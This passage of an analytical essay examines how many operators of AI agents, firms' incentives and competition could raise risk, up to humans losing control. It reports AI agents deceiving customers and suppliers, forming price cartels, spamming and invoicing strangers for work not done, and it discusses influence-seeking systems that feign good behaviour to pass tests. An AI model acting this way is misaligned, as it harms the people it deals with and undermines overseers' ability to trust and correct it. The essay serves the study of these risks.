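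The unilateralist's curse arises only when any one person can act without the others' consent, one person's action is enough to produce the outcome for everyone, people's errors are at least partly independent, and people act on their own estimates without allowing for the others'. Publishing model weights can meet these conditions. If ten laboratories each have a model with dangerous biological skills and nine keep theirs private, a release by the tenth still makes those skills available to everyone, and nobody can recall the copies. A shop's decision to use a refund agent doesn't meet the conditions, because other shops can still decide for themselves.

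Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back enough to cancel the bias, for example by pooling their information, voting, or demanding a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, four people do best if they act only on estimates above 1 instead of above 0.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* objects that sensible people would hold back anyway, because each person's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably saw reasons against acting. In one example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a paper would be harmful to publish. If everyone followed their own judgement, a harmful paper would be published about 99% of the time. Rational people who judge the paper harmless would publish it only about 15% of the time, which cuts the risk of a harmful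 paper being published to about 43%. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. So even on this more hopeful account, the group does badly unless its members talk to each other, which operators can't do if they don't know about each other.

Another objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as examples, and argues that punishment, loyalty and habit already discourage people from defying their group. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had followed a rule of conformity, but they suspect that people remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.

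Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it applies. A chemist who sends a promising but possibly toxic molecule on for further testing does little harm, because that testing exists to catch the danger. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories. His distinction seems to apply to agents too, since an over-optimistic operator is a much smaller problem when somebody else can still stop or reverse what the agent does.

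### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some actions leave no later chance to catch the mistake. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He concludes that many cities would have been lost, since among millions of people a few would want to destroy one. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

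The hypothesis concerns a world in which states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false.

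He compares two technologies that each take a team of five semi-skilled people a year of work to use. The first produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably survive if this were possible. The second produces a biological agent that can kill billions from one release, and civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The number of capable teams and their motives are the same in both cases, but one success does far more harm in the second.

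Bostrom also describes a vulnerability that requires no malice, in which a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage and the total is devastating. His example is severe global warming. Careless operators could fit this pattern if their agents each did a little harm to something everyone depends on, such as trust in online communication. This kind of harm does grow with the number of operators, but it usually accumulates slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

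The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or any similar threat. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the unilateralist's curse paper, as saying that he looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors do and did not find one. Hanson also warns that extreme and unlikely cases are a poor basis for policy.

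The missing trend is good evidence against a steady rise in danger but weaker evidence against a sudden jump. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out. Its inhabitants would have no experience of fire until they knew enough chemistry to start one. That fire could spread across the planet, and their past safety would have given them almost no information about the risk.

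*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies more optimistically that dangerous inventions can have antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment would reduce the harm from an engineered disease, so faster progress by more people might shorten the period of danger. The essay also regards the global surveillance that Bostrom considers as a serious risk in itself. Its case for speed depends on every dangerous technology having an antidote that arrives in time, and a vaccine that takes two years to develop would be too late for a pathogen released next year.

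Another way to reduce the danger is to shrink the group that would use such a technology. Ćirković proposes programmes to draw people out of extremism and a map of future technologies that would identify the dangerous ones in advance. Neither measure would do much to prevent accidents by people with ordinary motives.

### Whether one cheap failure can be catastrophic

How risk grows with the number of operators depends mostly on whether a single failure by someone with few resources can be catastrophic. If each operator has a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing a catastrophe alone, the yearly risk is 0.1% with 1,000 operators and 63% with a million. At that point even an excellent average safety record is no protection, and survival depends on limiting the number of capable operators. If no operator can do more than modest damage, a million of them will cause many accidents, but only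 failures that coincide or accumulate will endanger civilisation. Varied models, independent monitors and quick repairs can reduce those failures.

The relationship between risk and the number of operators probably differs across uses of AI. Nielsen calls simple and cheap methods of mass destruction "recipes for ruin", and thinks many disagreements about extinction risk come down to whether such recipes exist. He notes that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on the state of the world, not only on the laws of physics, since a pathogen that would devastate one population may do little to an immune one. Similarly, a software attack that would be disastrous today may fail once everyone has installed a patch. The number of operators the world can safely tolerate therefore depends on how well it can withstand the most harmful of them.

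## Why would a firm deploy poorly aligned agents?

How careful an operator is depends partly on how much carelessness costs it. A firm that means no harm may still profit from running an agent that harms other people, because it never has to pay for much of that harm.

### What the owner can measure

The owner of the online shop wants loyal customers and an honest profit, but from week to week she can count only revenue, refunds and closed complaints. Suppose 1,000 customers complain each month and 400 of them are entitled to a $30 refund. An honest agent pays out $12,000. An agent that lies to a quarter of those 400 and gets away with it pays out $9,000, so it looks $3,000 better. Hiring someone to read all the conversations, at three minutes each and $30 an hour, would cost the owner $1,500 a month, and she would find that she owed customers another $3,000.

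Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare giving an agent goals to writing a contract, because neither goals nor contracts can cover every situation. An agent may therefore be very good at optimising while nobody is sure what it is optimising. A human clerk fills many of the gaps out of ordinary decency or fear of losing the job. Whether an agent fills them equally well depends on its training, which a shop owner who deploys it never sees.

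Firms have a strong reason to want agents that obey them. An agent that pays a fraudster or deletes the order records hurts its owner first, so developers who sell disobedient agents lose customers. But an agent can obey its operator and still be dishonest with everyone else, and some operators would see that as a benefit. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed an operator's instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

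### Time and rivals

Testing an agent takes time, and a rival may use that time to launch. Suppose two firms compete for customers worth $10 million in total. If they launch together, they get $5 million each. If one launches while the other is still testing, the early firm gets $8 million and the late one $2 million. Suppose also that testing removes a risk that would otherwise cost a firm $2 million on average. The table shows what one firm can expect to earn in each case.

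| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | $5 million | $2 million |
| Firm skips testing | $6 million | $3 million |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns $1 million more by skipping the tests. If both firms therefore skip them, each earns $3 million instead of the $5 million each would have earned if both had tested.

The result depends on how much a head start is worth. If the early firm got only $6 million and the late one $4 million, each would do better to test, regardless of what the other did. A shop that adds a refund agent a month after its competitors probably loses very little. The pressure to skip testing should be strongest in new markets where the first product to catch on tends to keep its customers. The result also depends on the $2 million, which is only the part of the expected harm that the firm itself pays for.

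### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

Suppose a firm with $200 million in assets earns $10 million from deploying agents that have a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, for instance by corrupting the payment records of thousands of businesses. Even if a court orders the firm to compensate every victim in full, it can pay no more than $200 million.

- The firm expects to gain 10 − 0.01 × 200 = $8 million.
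- Society expects to lose 0.01 × 5,000 − 10 = $40 million.

The firm therefore goes ahead. (If customers also benefit by more than they pay, society's loss is smaller, but they would have to gain an extra $40 million to cancel it.)

When someone's decision harms other people, economists call the harm an externality. Courts can correct many externalities by making the firm responsible pay for the harm. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed a case they cannot correct, the judgment-proof problem, in which the person who caused the harm has too little money to pay for it. Such a person takes too little care and engages in too many risky activities, even if courts never make mistakes.

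Both effects appear in the example. The deployment stops being worthwhile for society once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.2%, but the firm would accept any chance below 5%. If further testing would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent $25 million of expected harm but save the firm only $1 million, so a firm that cares only about money would pay no more than $1 million for the tests.

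A firm with $6 billion would have to pay for all the damage from a disaster, so it would not deploy the agents. A start-up with $5 million would expect to lose only $50,000. Cheaper agents mostly bring in operators like the start-up, which have the least to lose.

When a firm goes bankrupt, its founders lose their company, its managers lose their jobs, and some of them may face criminal charges. This probably makes many of them more careful than you would expect from the arithmetic. But if $300 million of harm is enough to bankrupt a firm, the fear of bankruptcy gives it little additional reason to prevent a $5 billion disaster.

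Full insurance could discourage the deployment, but the firm is unlikely to buy it unless a customer or the law requires it. A fair premium from an insurer able to pay the whole $5 billion would be at least $50 million, which would show the firm that the deployment is a bad idea. The firm has little reason to pay that much, because its own expected loss is only $2 million. Shavell recognized that this is true in general of people who cannot pay for the harm they do.

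If the worst possible harm were $100 million, the firm could pay for it in full, and the expected gain would be the same $9 million for the firm and for society.

### When a team of agents gets better results

A firm may also get worse conduct from its AI agents because it chose the system that performed best. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, working either as a single agent or as a team of agents with different roles.

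In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants writing a proposal for a client. The researchers based each of these tasks on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program was a news recommender that could attract more views by promoting false stories. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients a hospital should treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

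The teams did better than the single agent on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the proposals, ethics meant how well they followed the principles Anthropic trains Claude on, and the teams scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point scale. Part of this gap arose because the single agent refused the job more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Because a language model had graded the proposals, the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent's proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' averaged 0.38.

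Dividing the work seems to explain much of the difference. An agent that only had to prepare financial projections or search the web did not consider how the whole proposal would affect people. Some agents objected, but colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers didn't help much either. In one run, an agent that had written a balanced news-ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Shen and colleagues tried 90 team structures for the consultancy and found little difference between them.

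The choice of model mattered more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale in the consulting tasks and almost vanished in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. The teams' business advantage in the consulting tasks also fell, from 0.55 to 0.06. Much of the Opus 4.1 teams' apparent business advantage may therefore have come from proposing things the single agent would not. The GPT models showed little or no ethics gap, in GPT-4.1's case because the single agent already scored badly on ethics.

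The consulting scores measure how a grader rated a business plan, not how much money the plan made, and the researchers chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict. The results therefore don't show how often teams behave worse in ordinary work. But they do mean that a firm could test one agent, find it well behaved, then switch to a team for better results and get worse conduct without warning.

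### Vending-Bench and its cartels

Andon Labs has tracked how successive models behave in a longer simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, some of whom are swindlers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Andon Labs tells the model that its main goal is to maximise profit and that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately.

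Claude Opus 4.6 ended its year running a vending machine business with $8,017, well ahead of its rivals from OpenAI and Google. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Inc. reported that the model invented lower quotes to push a supplier's prices down and organised a price cartel in the Arena.

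Its successor, Opus 4.7, earned more and behaved in similar ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, explains that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic therefore left this training out of Opus 4.8.

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported that it could find no case of the earlier deception. The model still joined price cartels, though less often, and once raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to with competitors. It was also much worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. At the highest reasoning setting, its final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

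That comparison probably overstates how much the removed training increased earnings. Andon Labs thought that Opus 4.8 produced so much reasoning at the highest setting that it kept losing track of earlier events. One setting lower, it made $5,787 against $7,971 for Opus 4.7, a drop of 27% rather than the 73% at the highest setting. The two models may also differ in other ways. Still, the developer had found a training method that made its model earn more but behave less honestly, and at the time it could not keep the higher earnings without the dishonesty. Anthropic said it was working on training that would restore the business skills without the misconduct.

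Cartels soon became more common again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in separate business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 gained little from its tactics, since it finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) extends the comparison to September. The balances below are averages for models running alone, while most of the evidence on cartels comes from the Arena.

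| Model | Final balance | Deception | Price cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | none | none reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | yes | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | yes | in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | yes | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | yes | none |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | yes | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | none found | yes, but fewer |

The most profitable model never lied, so a firm does not have to choose between honesty and profit. But a lie can still be profitable in a particular deal. Opus 5.5, which was paying $1.35 for a soda, told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price.

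Profit alone would also give a firm no good reason to choose the model that never lied over the one that did. A simulated year costs about $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After fees, Astra is ahead by less than $400, which is well within the margin of error on its score.

These models were under unusually strong pressure to win. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on another Anthropic system card, describes an Arena prompt that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. Models also often realised they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Models might treat real customers better, and the counts of cartels and lies are not estimates for real shops. But Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about 30 times under the same kind of pressure, so the setting alone does not explain the cartels.

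A firm may not want to stop its agent from fixing prices, because the firm keeps the extra money. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence from experiments and real markets that independent pricing algorithms can arrive at prices above the competitive level. They also suggest that a company could sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high. Each firm would be happy with its agent, even though none had asked for a cartel.

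### Growth, founders and investors

A firm that seeks growth for profit stops expanding when new customers cost more than they are expected to bring in, but a firm whose leaders want size, market share or fame for its own sake keeps expanding as long as it can find the money. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since many start-ups lose money for years in the hope of later profits, but they respond differently to penalties. An expected fine of $12 million would make a profit-seeking firm abandon a deployment that earns $10 million, while a founder who cares mainly about the number of users may accept the fine as long as she can raise more money.

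Investors can push a founder who wants profit into behaving like one who wants growth. Suppose a start-up will be worth $20 million if it tests its agents carefully. If it launches at once, it has a 10% chance of being worth $500 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. A founder whose savings are all in the company might well prefer the safe $20 million. An investor with stakes in 100 such companies would prefer the quick launch, which is worth $50 million on average, and would lose no more than her stakes if the agents harmed strangers. If she offers more money only to companies whose user numbers double every year, the founder has to pursue growth even if he would rather test carefully.

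Growth may also stay profitable for longer when agents do the work. Hadfield and Koh point out that firms' growth has been limited partly because people are slow to share what they know and need supervision. Agents can pass on information almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others.

Some companies have already tried handing entire businesses to agents, with poor results. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it instead invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately.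 The agents were dealing with real people, so their behavior can't be excused as harmless conduct in a simulation.

Andon Labs ran a stricter test in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, had no human help, could not send unsolicited messages, and had to make refunds easy. All 15 businesses lost money, about $2,700 in total, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales.

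For now, few founders will get rich by leaving agents to run a company, and the losses should discourage many of them. But a three-day test is weak evidence about a business that takes months to find customers, and each attempt costs a few hundred dollars, so people can afford to keep trying.

Failing businesses may also be more dangerous than successful ones. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Coke*, simulated an economy of small agent-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and that the options available for recovering them were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. A firm's owners face a similar temptation when its money runs low, because a court can't take anything from a company that is already worth nothing.

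### What customers, insurers and courts catch

Harming people is often bad for business. Customers leave a bank whose agent loses their money, insurers raise its premiums, and its victims know whom to sue. Developers also have reputations to protect, which may be one reason Anthropic removed profitable training and published what the change had cost. Even in the short Bottleneck Labs test, email providers blocked Qwen within days, and one recipient of Grok's spam complained about it in public. These pressures work best when the harm is easy to notice and trace, falls on someone who can leave or sue, and costs less than the firm's total assets.

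Whether the refund lie is profitable depends largely on how many customers notice it. The shop saves $3,000 a month by deceiving 100 customers, who are each unlikely to hire a lawyer over $30. If each customer who finds out costs the shop $200 in lost sales and bad reviews, lying pays as long as fewer than 15 of them find out.

People who are not customers have even less influence. A supplier who gives a discount because of an invented quote may never learn the truth, and a job seeker who receives spam can't punish the sender by buying less from it. Customers of a cartel gain nothing by switching to a competitor, because it charges the same price. And when thousands of firms each make online messages a little less trustworthy, no court can say how much of the damage any one firm did.

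Some agents may do most of their harm where their owners are least likely to face consequences for it. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers pushed it to, but it lied in negotiations and fixed prices. Andon Labs speculates that what it would refuse to do depended less on how harmful an act was than on how easily somebody could detect it.

Some disasters would cause more damage than anyone could pay for, and even a perfect court could not remedy them afterward. A large company with a well-known name and billions in assets has good reason to prevent most lesser harms, but a two-person firm that can close and reopen under another name can ignore many of them.

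## Could an economy of growth-seeking firms escape human control?

When one firm runs a dishonest agent, its customers can leave and a court can fine the firm. These remedies depend on people still running most of the economy around the firm, and several writers argue that competition could undermine that condition. If agents take over enough of the managing, trading and supervising, people may lose the ability to change what companies do, even if no AI system seizes power.

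Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, Dan Hendrycks, and Jan Kulveit and his co-authors have made the best-known versions of this argument. They disagree about how misaligned any single agent has to be.

### Christiano: goals that people can measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals that they can't. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. The argument then runs as follows:

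- Machine learning can try huge numbers of strategies, so it is much better at reaching goals that people can measure than goals that they can't.
- People therefore give AI systems measurable substitutes for what they want, such as profit instead of value to customers, or reported crime instead of actual crime.
- As the systems improve, the substitutes and the real goals come apart. A company can raise its profits by manipulating customers, and a police force can reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.
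- People notice and fix the measures for a while. Eventually the economy becomes too complex for them to follow, and they hand the fixing to systems that also pursue measurable targets.

An agent that talks customers out of complaining would mislead even a consumer agency that counts complaints. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

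The rest of his scenario is about influence-seeking, which means acting to gain resources, reach or power, whatever the final goal. His examples include corrupt bureaucrats and "companies obsessed with growth". Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an influence-seeking system gains influence by scoring well, because people give successful systems more to do. Testing for good behaviour may not remove such a system, since the system gains most by appearing well behaved.

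An influence-seeking system might be useful for years. Christiano thinks such systems would stop cooperating once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could set off the failures, and people would probably be unable to get rid of the systems afterwards.

He did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking. A system might learn to do roughly what people want before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to. But because influence is useful for many goals, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. Engineers who keep adjusting an automated company until it performs better are also searching by trial and error, so a whole firm could come to seek influence in the same way.

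### Critch: the production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a failure that starts with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software works so well that managers let it run their departments, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, because they can close a deal faster than people can. Critch calls these companies the production web, and together they eventually make everything they need.

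At each step, people have an ordinary reason not to intervene. Workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are cheap, so courts that judge companies by consumer welfare find no harm. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they can't shut them down because they depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

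Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up and governments that demand detailed reports. Countries with loose rules then attract the companies and grow quickly, while strict countries relax their rules or fall behind. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls the process behind them a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, if you distract one member of a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

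Fixing or closing one company would achieve little, because competition would push another to take its place. Critch wants agents to have strong preferences against marginalising people, and also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a milder form of this pressure. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $40,000 a year, but the worker then spends less, which costs the firms in the industry $50,000 in total. A monopolist would keep the worker because it would bear the whole loss. With 100 equal firms, each bears only $500 of the loss from replacing its own worker, so every firm replaces one, and each ends up $10,000 worse off a year. The paper finds the problem most severe in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI, not among dominant technology firms. Its model has one sector, one period and identical firms. It explains why firms might automate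 too much, but doesn't address how people would lose control of them.

Today's agents are far from able to sustain a production web, since even the small businesses researchers have handed them lost money. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model in which AI agents can form their own organisations, suggests that firms might shrink at first as human managers get more done with agents. The early stages could therefore look like a boom in small businesses run by people.

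### Hendrycks: natural selection among agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will shape AI agents much as it shapes living things. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three conditions because firms adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

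Hendrycks also argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads one's own kind at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and it can also use illegal methods. He expects it to do better on the whole, so more firms will copy it. Some developers may build agents that care about people, but he expects those agents to lose to others that don't.

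However, extra options such as lying give little advantage if they rarely increase profits. GPT-6 Astra did not lie in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, yet it made more money than any other model. Hendrycks himself accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether selection alone could change how agents behave. They gave arithmetic problems to 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, but paid one unit for every token it wrote. An agent that used about 309 tokens, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that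 had reworded copies of the most profitable agents' instructions.

Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. The instructions that survived included "Silence is mandatory", which saved tokens but stopped the agents from working through the problems. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned this. Accuracy rose to 94% in a different market that fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens.

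The researchers cite a dispute over whether AI systems are subject to natural selection in any worrying sense. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argued in 2026 that they are domesticated rather than feral, in the sense that livestock are domesticated because farmers decide which animals breed. The experiment partly supports both sides. Its market rules determined which agents survived, as a farmer's choices would, but they also produced a trait nobody had asked for. Real customers would soon stop paying for wrong answers if they could recognise them, so this kind of selection is most dangerous where people can't check the work.

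### How fast could growth-seeking firms take over?

Suppose that firms which reinvest everything grow 10% a year, while firms that pay out some of their profits grow 4%. The reinvesting firms start with 1% of the economy, so they are 1/99 the size of the rest. That ratio grows by a factor of 1.10/1.04 each year, and they hold half the economy when it reaches 1. The time this takes is

ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.04) ≈ 82 years.

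If the growth rates are 50% and 20%, it takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.50/1.20), or about 21 years. A society has far fewer chances to change its laws in that time than in 82 years.

The difference in growth also has to last. After ten years, the reinvesting firms would have only 1.7% of the economy in the slower case and 8.6% in the faster one. If they then ran out of new markets and grew no faster than everyone else, their share would stop rising.

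The answer therefore depends largely on how much growth a firm gives up by being careful. If careful firms grew 9.9% a year and careless ones 10%, the careless firms would need about 5,000 years to go from 1% of the economy to half. But waiting for human approval could slow a firm's growth by far more than a tenth of a percentage point once rivals' agents close deals in seconds. Nobody has measured this effect in an economy run largely by agents.

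Firms also copy each other, which the calculation leaves out. If careful firms see careless ones making more money, they can adopt the same policy in a few months, long before they would have lost much of the market.

### When competition rewards helpful agents

Selection does not have to work against people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a population of agents in which helping people uses up a fraction c of the resources that an agent could otherwise spend on making copies of itself. People reward agents that they think have helped, and a reward increases an agent's normal number of copies by a fraction B. If people judge correctly with probability s, selection favours agents that always help whenever

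(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

Suppose helping costs 10% and the reward is 20%. If people correctly judge which agents help 90% of the time, helping raises an agent's expected reward by 16 percentage points, so selection favours it. At 70% accuracy, the gain is only 8 points, which doesn't cover the cost. If people reward agents at random, selection never favours helping, even when every agent depends on human prosperity, because selfish agents benefit from that prosperity without bearing the cost of helping.

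Helping people can still survive as insurance, because when agents built on the same model fail together, people may choose to restore the ones that helped them. Suppose each generation of agents has a 2% chance of such a failure, helping puts an agent at a 10% disadvantage, people can tell perfectly which agents helped, and helping brings no other reward. Selection then favours agents that help 20% of the time. If the agents can restore themselves even a fifth as well as people can, that rate of helping falls to almost zero.

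Harsher penalties for selfish agents can backfire. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people misjudge agents 10% of the time. Helping reduces the number of copies an agent makes by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Genuinely helpful agents outcompete the others only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a punished agent's copies. Above that range, agents that pretend to help do better, because people sometimes punish helpful agents by mistake but never catch the pretenders.

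Judging agents also takes time and money, but everyone benefits from the result, so people are tempted to leave it to others. A customer who spends a day proving that a shop's agent lied about a $30 refund mostly helps the shop's other customers.

These numbers are illustrative, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that human organisations help decide which real systems spread. One result is reassuring for the near future. In their model, agents that need people to recover from failures cannot drive humanity to extinction, because the agents collapse as the human population falls.

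### Kulveit and colleagues: institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Another reason, which they think is easier to overlook, is that these systems need people to function. Wages make up around 60% of American output and consumer spending around 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

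If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this dependence weakens. Strikes become less effective, and workers stop receiving most of the income. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as has happened in some states funded by oil. Existing bad incentives also become more dangerous, because AI systems can follow them more effectively.

Institutions may not correct one another, because rich companies can lobby governments and shape public opinion. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, it becomes less dependent on taxes from those citizens, who now rely on it for their income.

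The outcome could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people get richer but have much less say in what the economy produces. For example, if an economy grows tenfold while people's total income only doubles, a 60% share of all income shrinks to 12%. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

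Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires an AI system to scheme or seek power. Their argument assumes less than the others, because each system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence.

| Argument | What drives the loss of control | Must some agents be misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurable goals | Targets come apart from what people want | Yes, though they may do exactly what their owners asked |
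| Christiano, influence-seeking | Training rewards systems that want influence | Yes |
| Critch | Companies compete to automate and trade faster | Disputed |
| Hendrycks | Firms copy the agents that spread best | Not at first, but selection makes them so |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | No |

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control even after developers align every individual agent. Better alignment would remove most of the danger if the main threat is the influence-seeking systems Christiano describes.

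### Hanson: why would smarter agents be worse?

Economists have long studied what happens when a principal, such as an investor, pays an agent, such as a fund manager, to act on the principal's behalf. The agent knows things the principal doesn't and can use them to take a little extra. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argues that Christiano's scenario does not fit the findings of this research.

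Hanson thinks that losses of this kind usually grow roughly in proportion to the work being done. If an owner loses 10% of what an agent produces, she keeps $90 when it produces $100 and $900 when it produces $1,000. For Christiano to be right, the losses would have to grow so much faster than the gains that people ended up worse off. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet they typically predict only modest losses. Hanson doubts that a 12-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom would do better with stupid advisers.

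In 1483, Richard became protector of his nephew Edward V, England's 12-year-old king, and took the throne within three months. One case is weak evidence about the average, but it shows the importance of an assumption common in the economic models, that someone other than the agent can enforce the agreement. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems increasingly do the enforcing as well. Hanson himself lists hidden information and easy coordination between agents among the things that make agents harder to manage, and both could be worse with thousands of copies of one model.

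Hanson's argument is stronger for the years in which human courts, auditors and rival suppliers still work, when cleverer agents should leave most owners better off even if the agents steal a little more. He also separates Christiano's fear from an older worry that AI systems might, without any cheating, earn and save enough money to own most of the world's capital.

### Would an honest manager warn the board?

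Some readers of Critch's story asked why an aligned AI manager would let its company destroy the conditions for human life. Competition explains why a company produces as much as it can, but not why the proceeds stop going to its owners. If food or oxygen became scarce, a manager that served its shareholders would warn them and spend the company's money to keep them alive.

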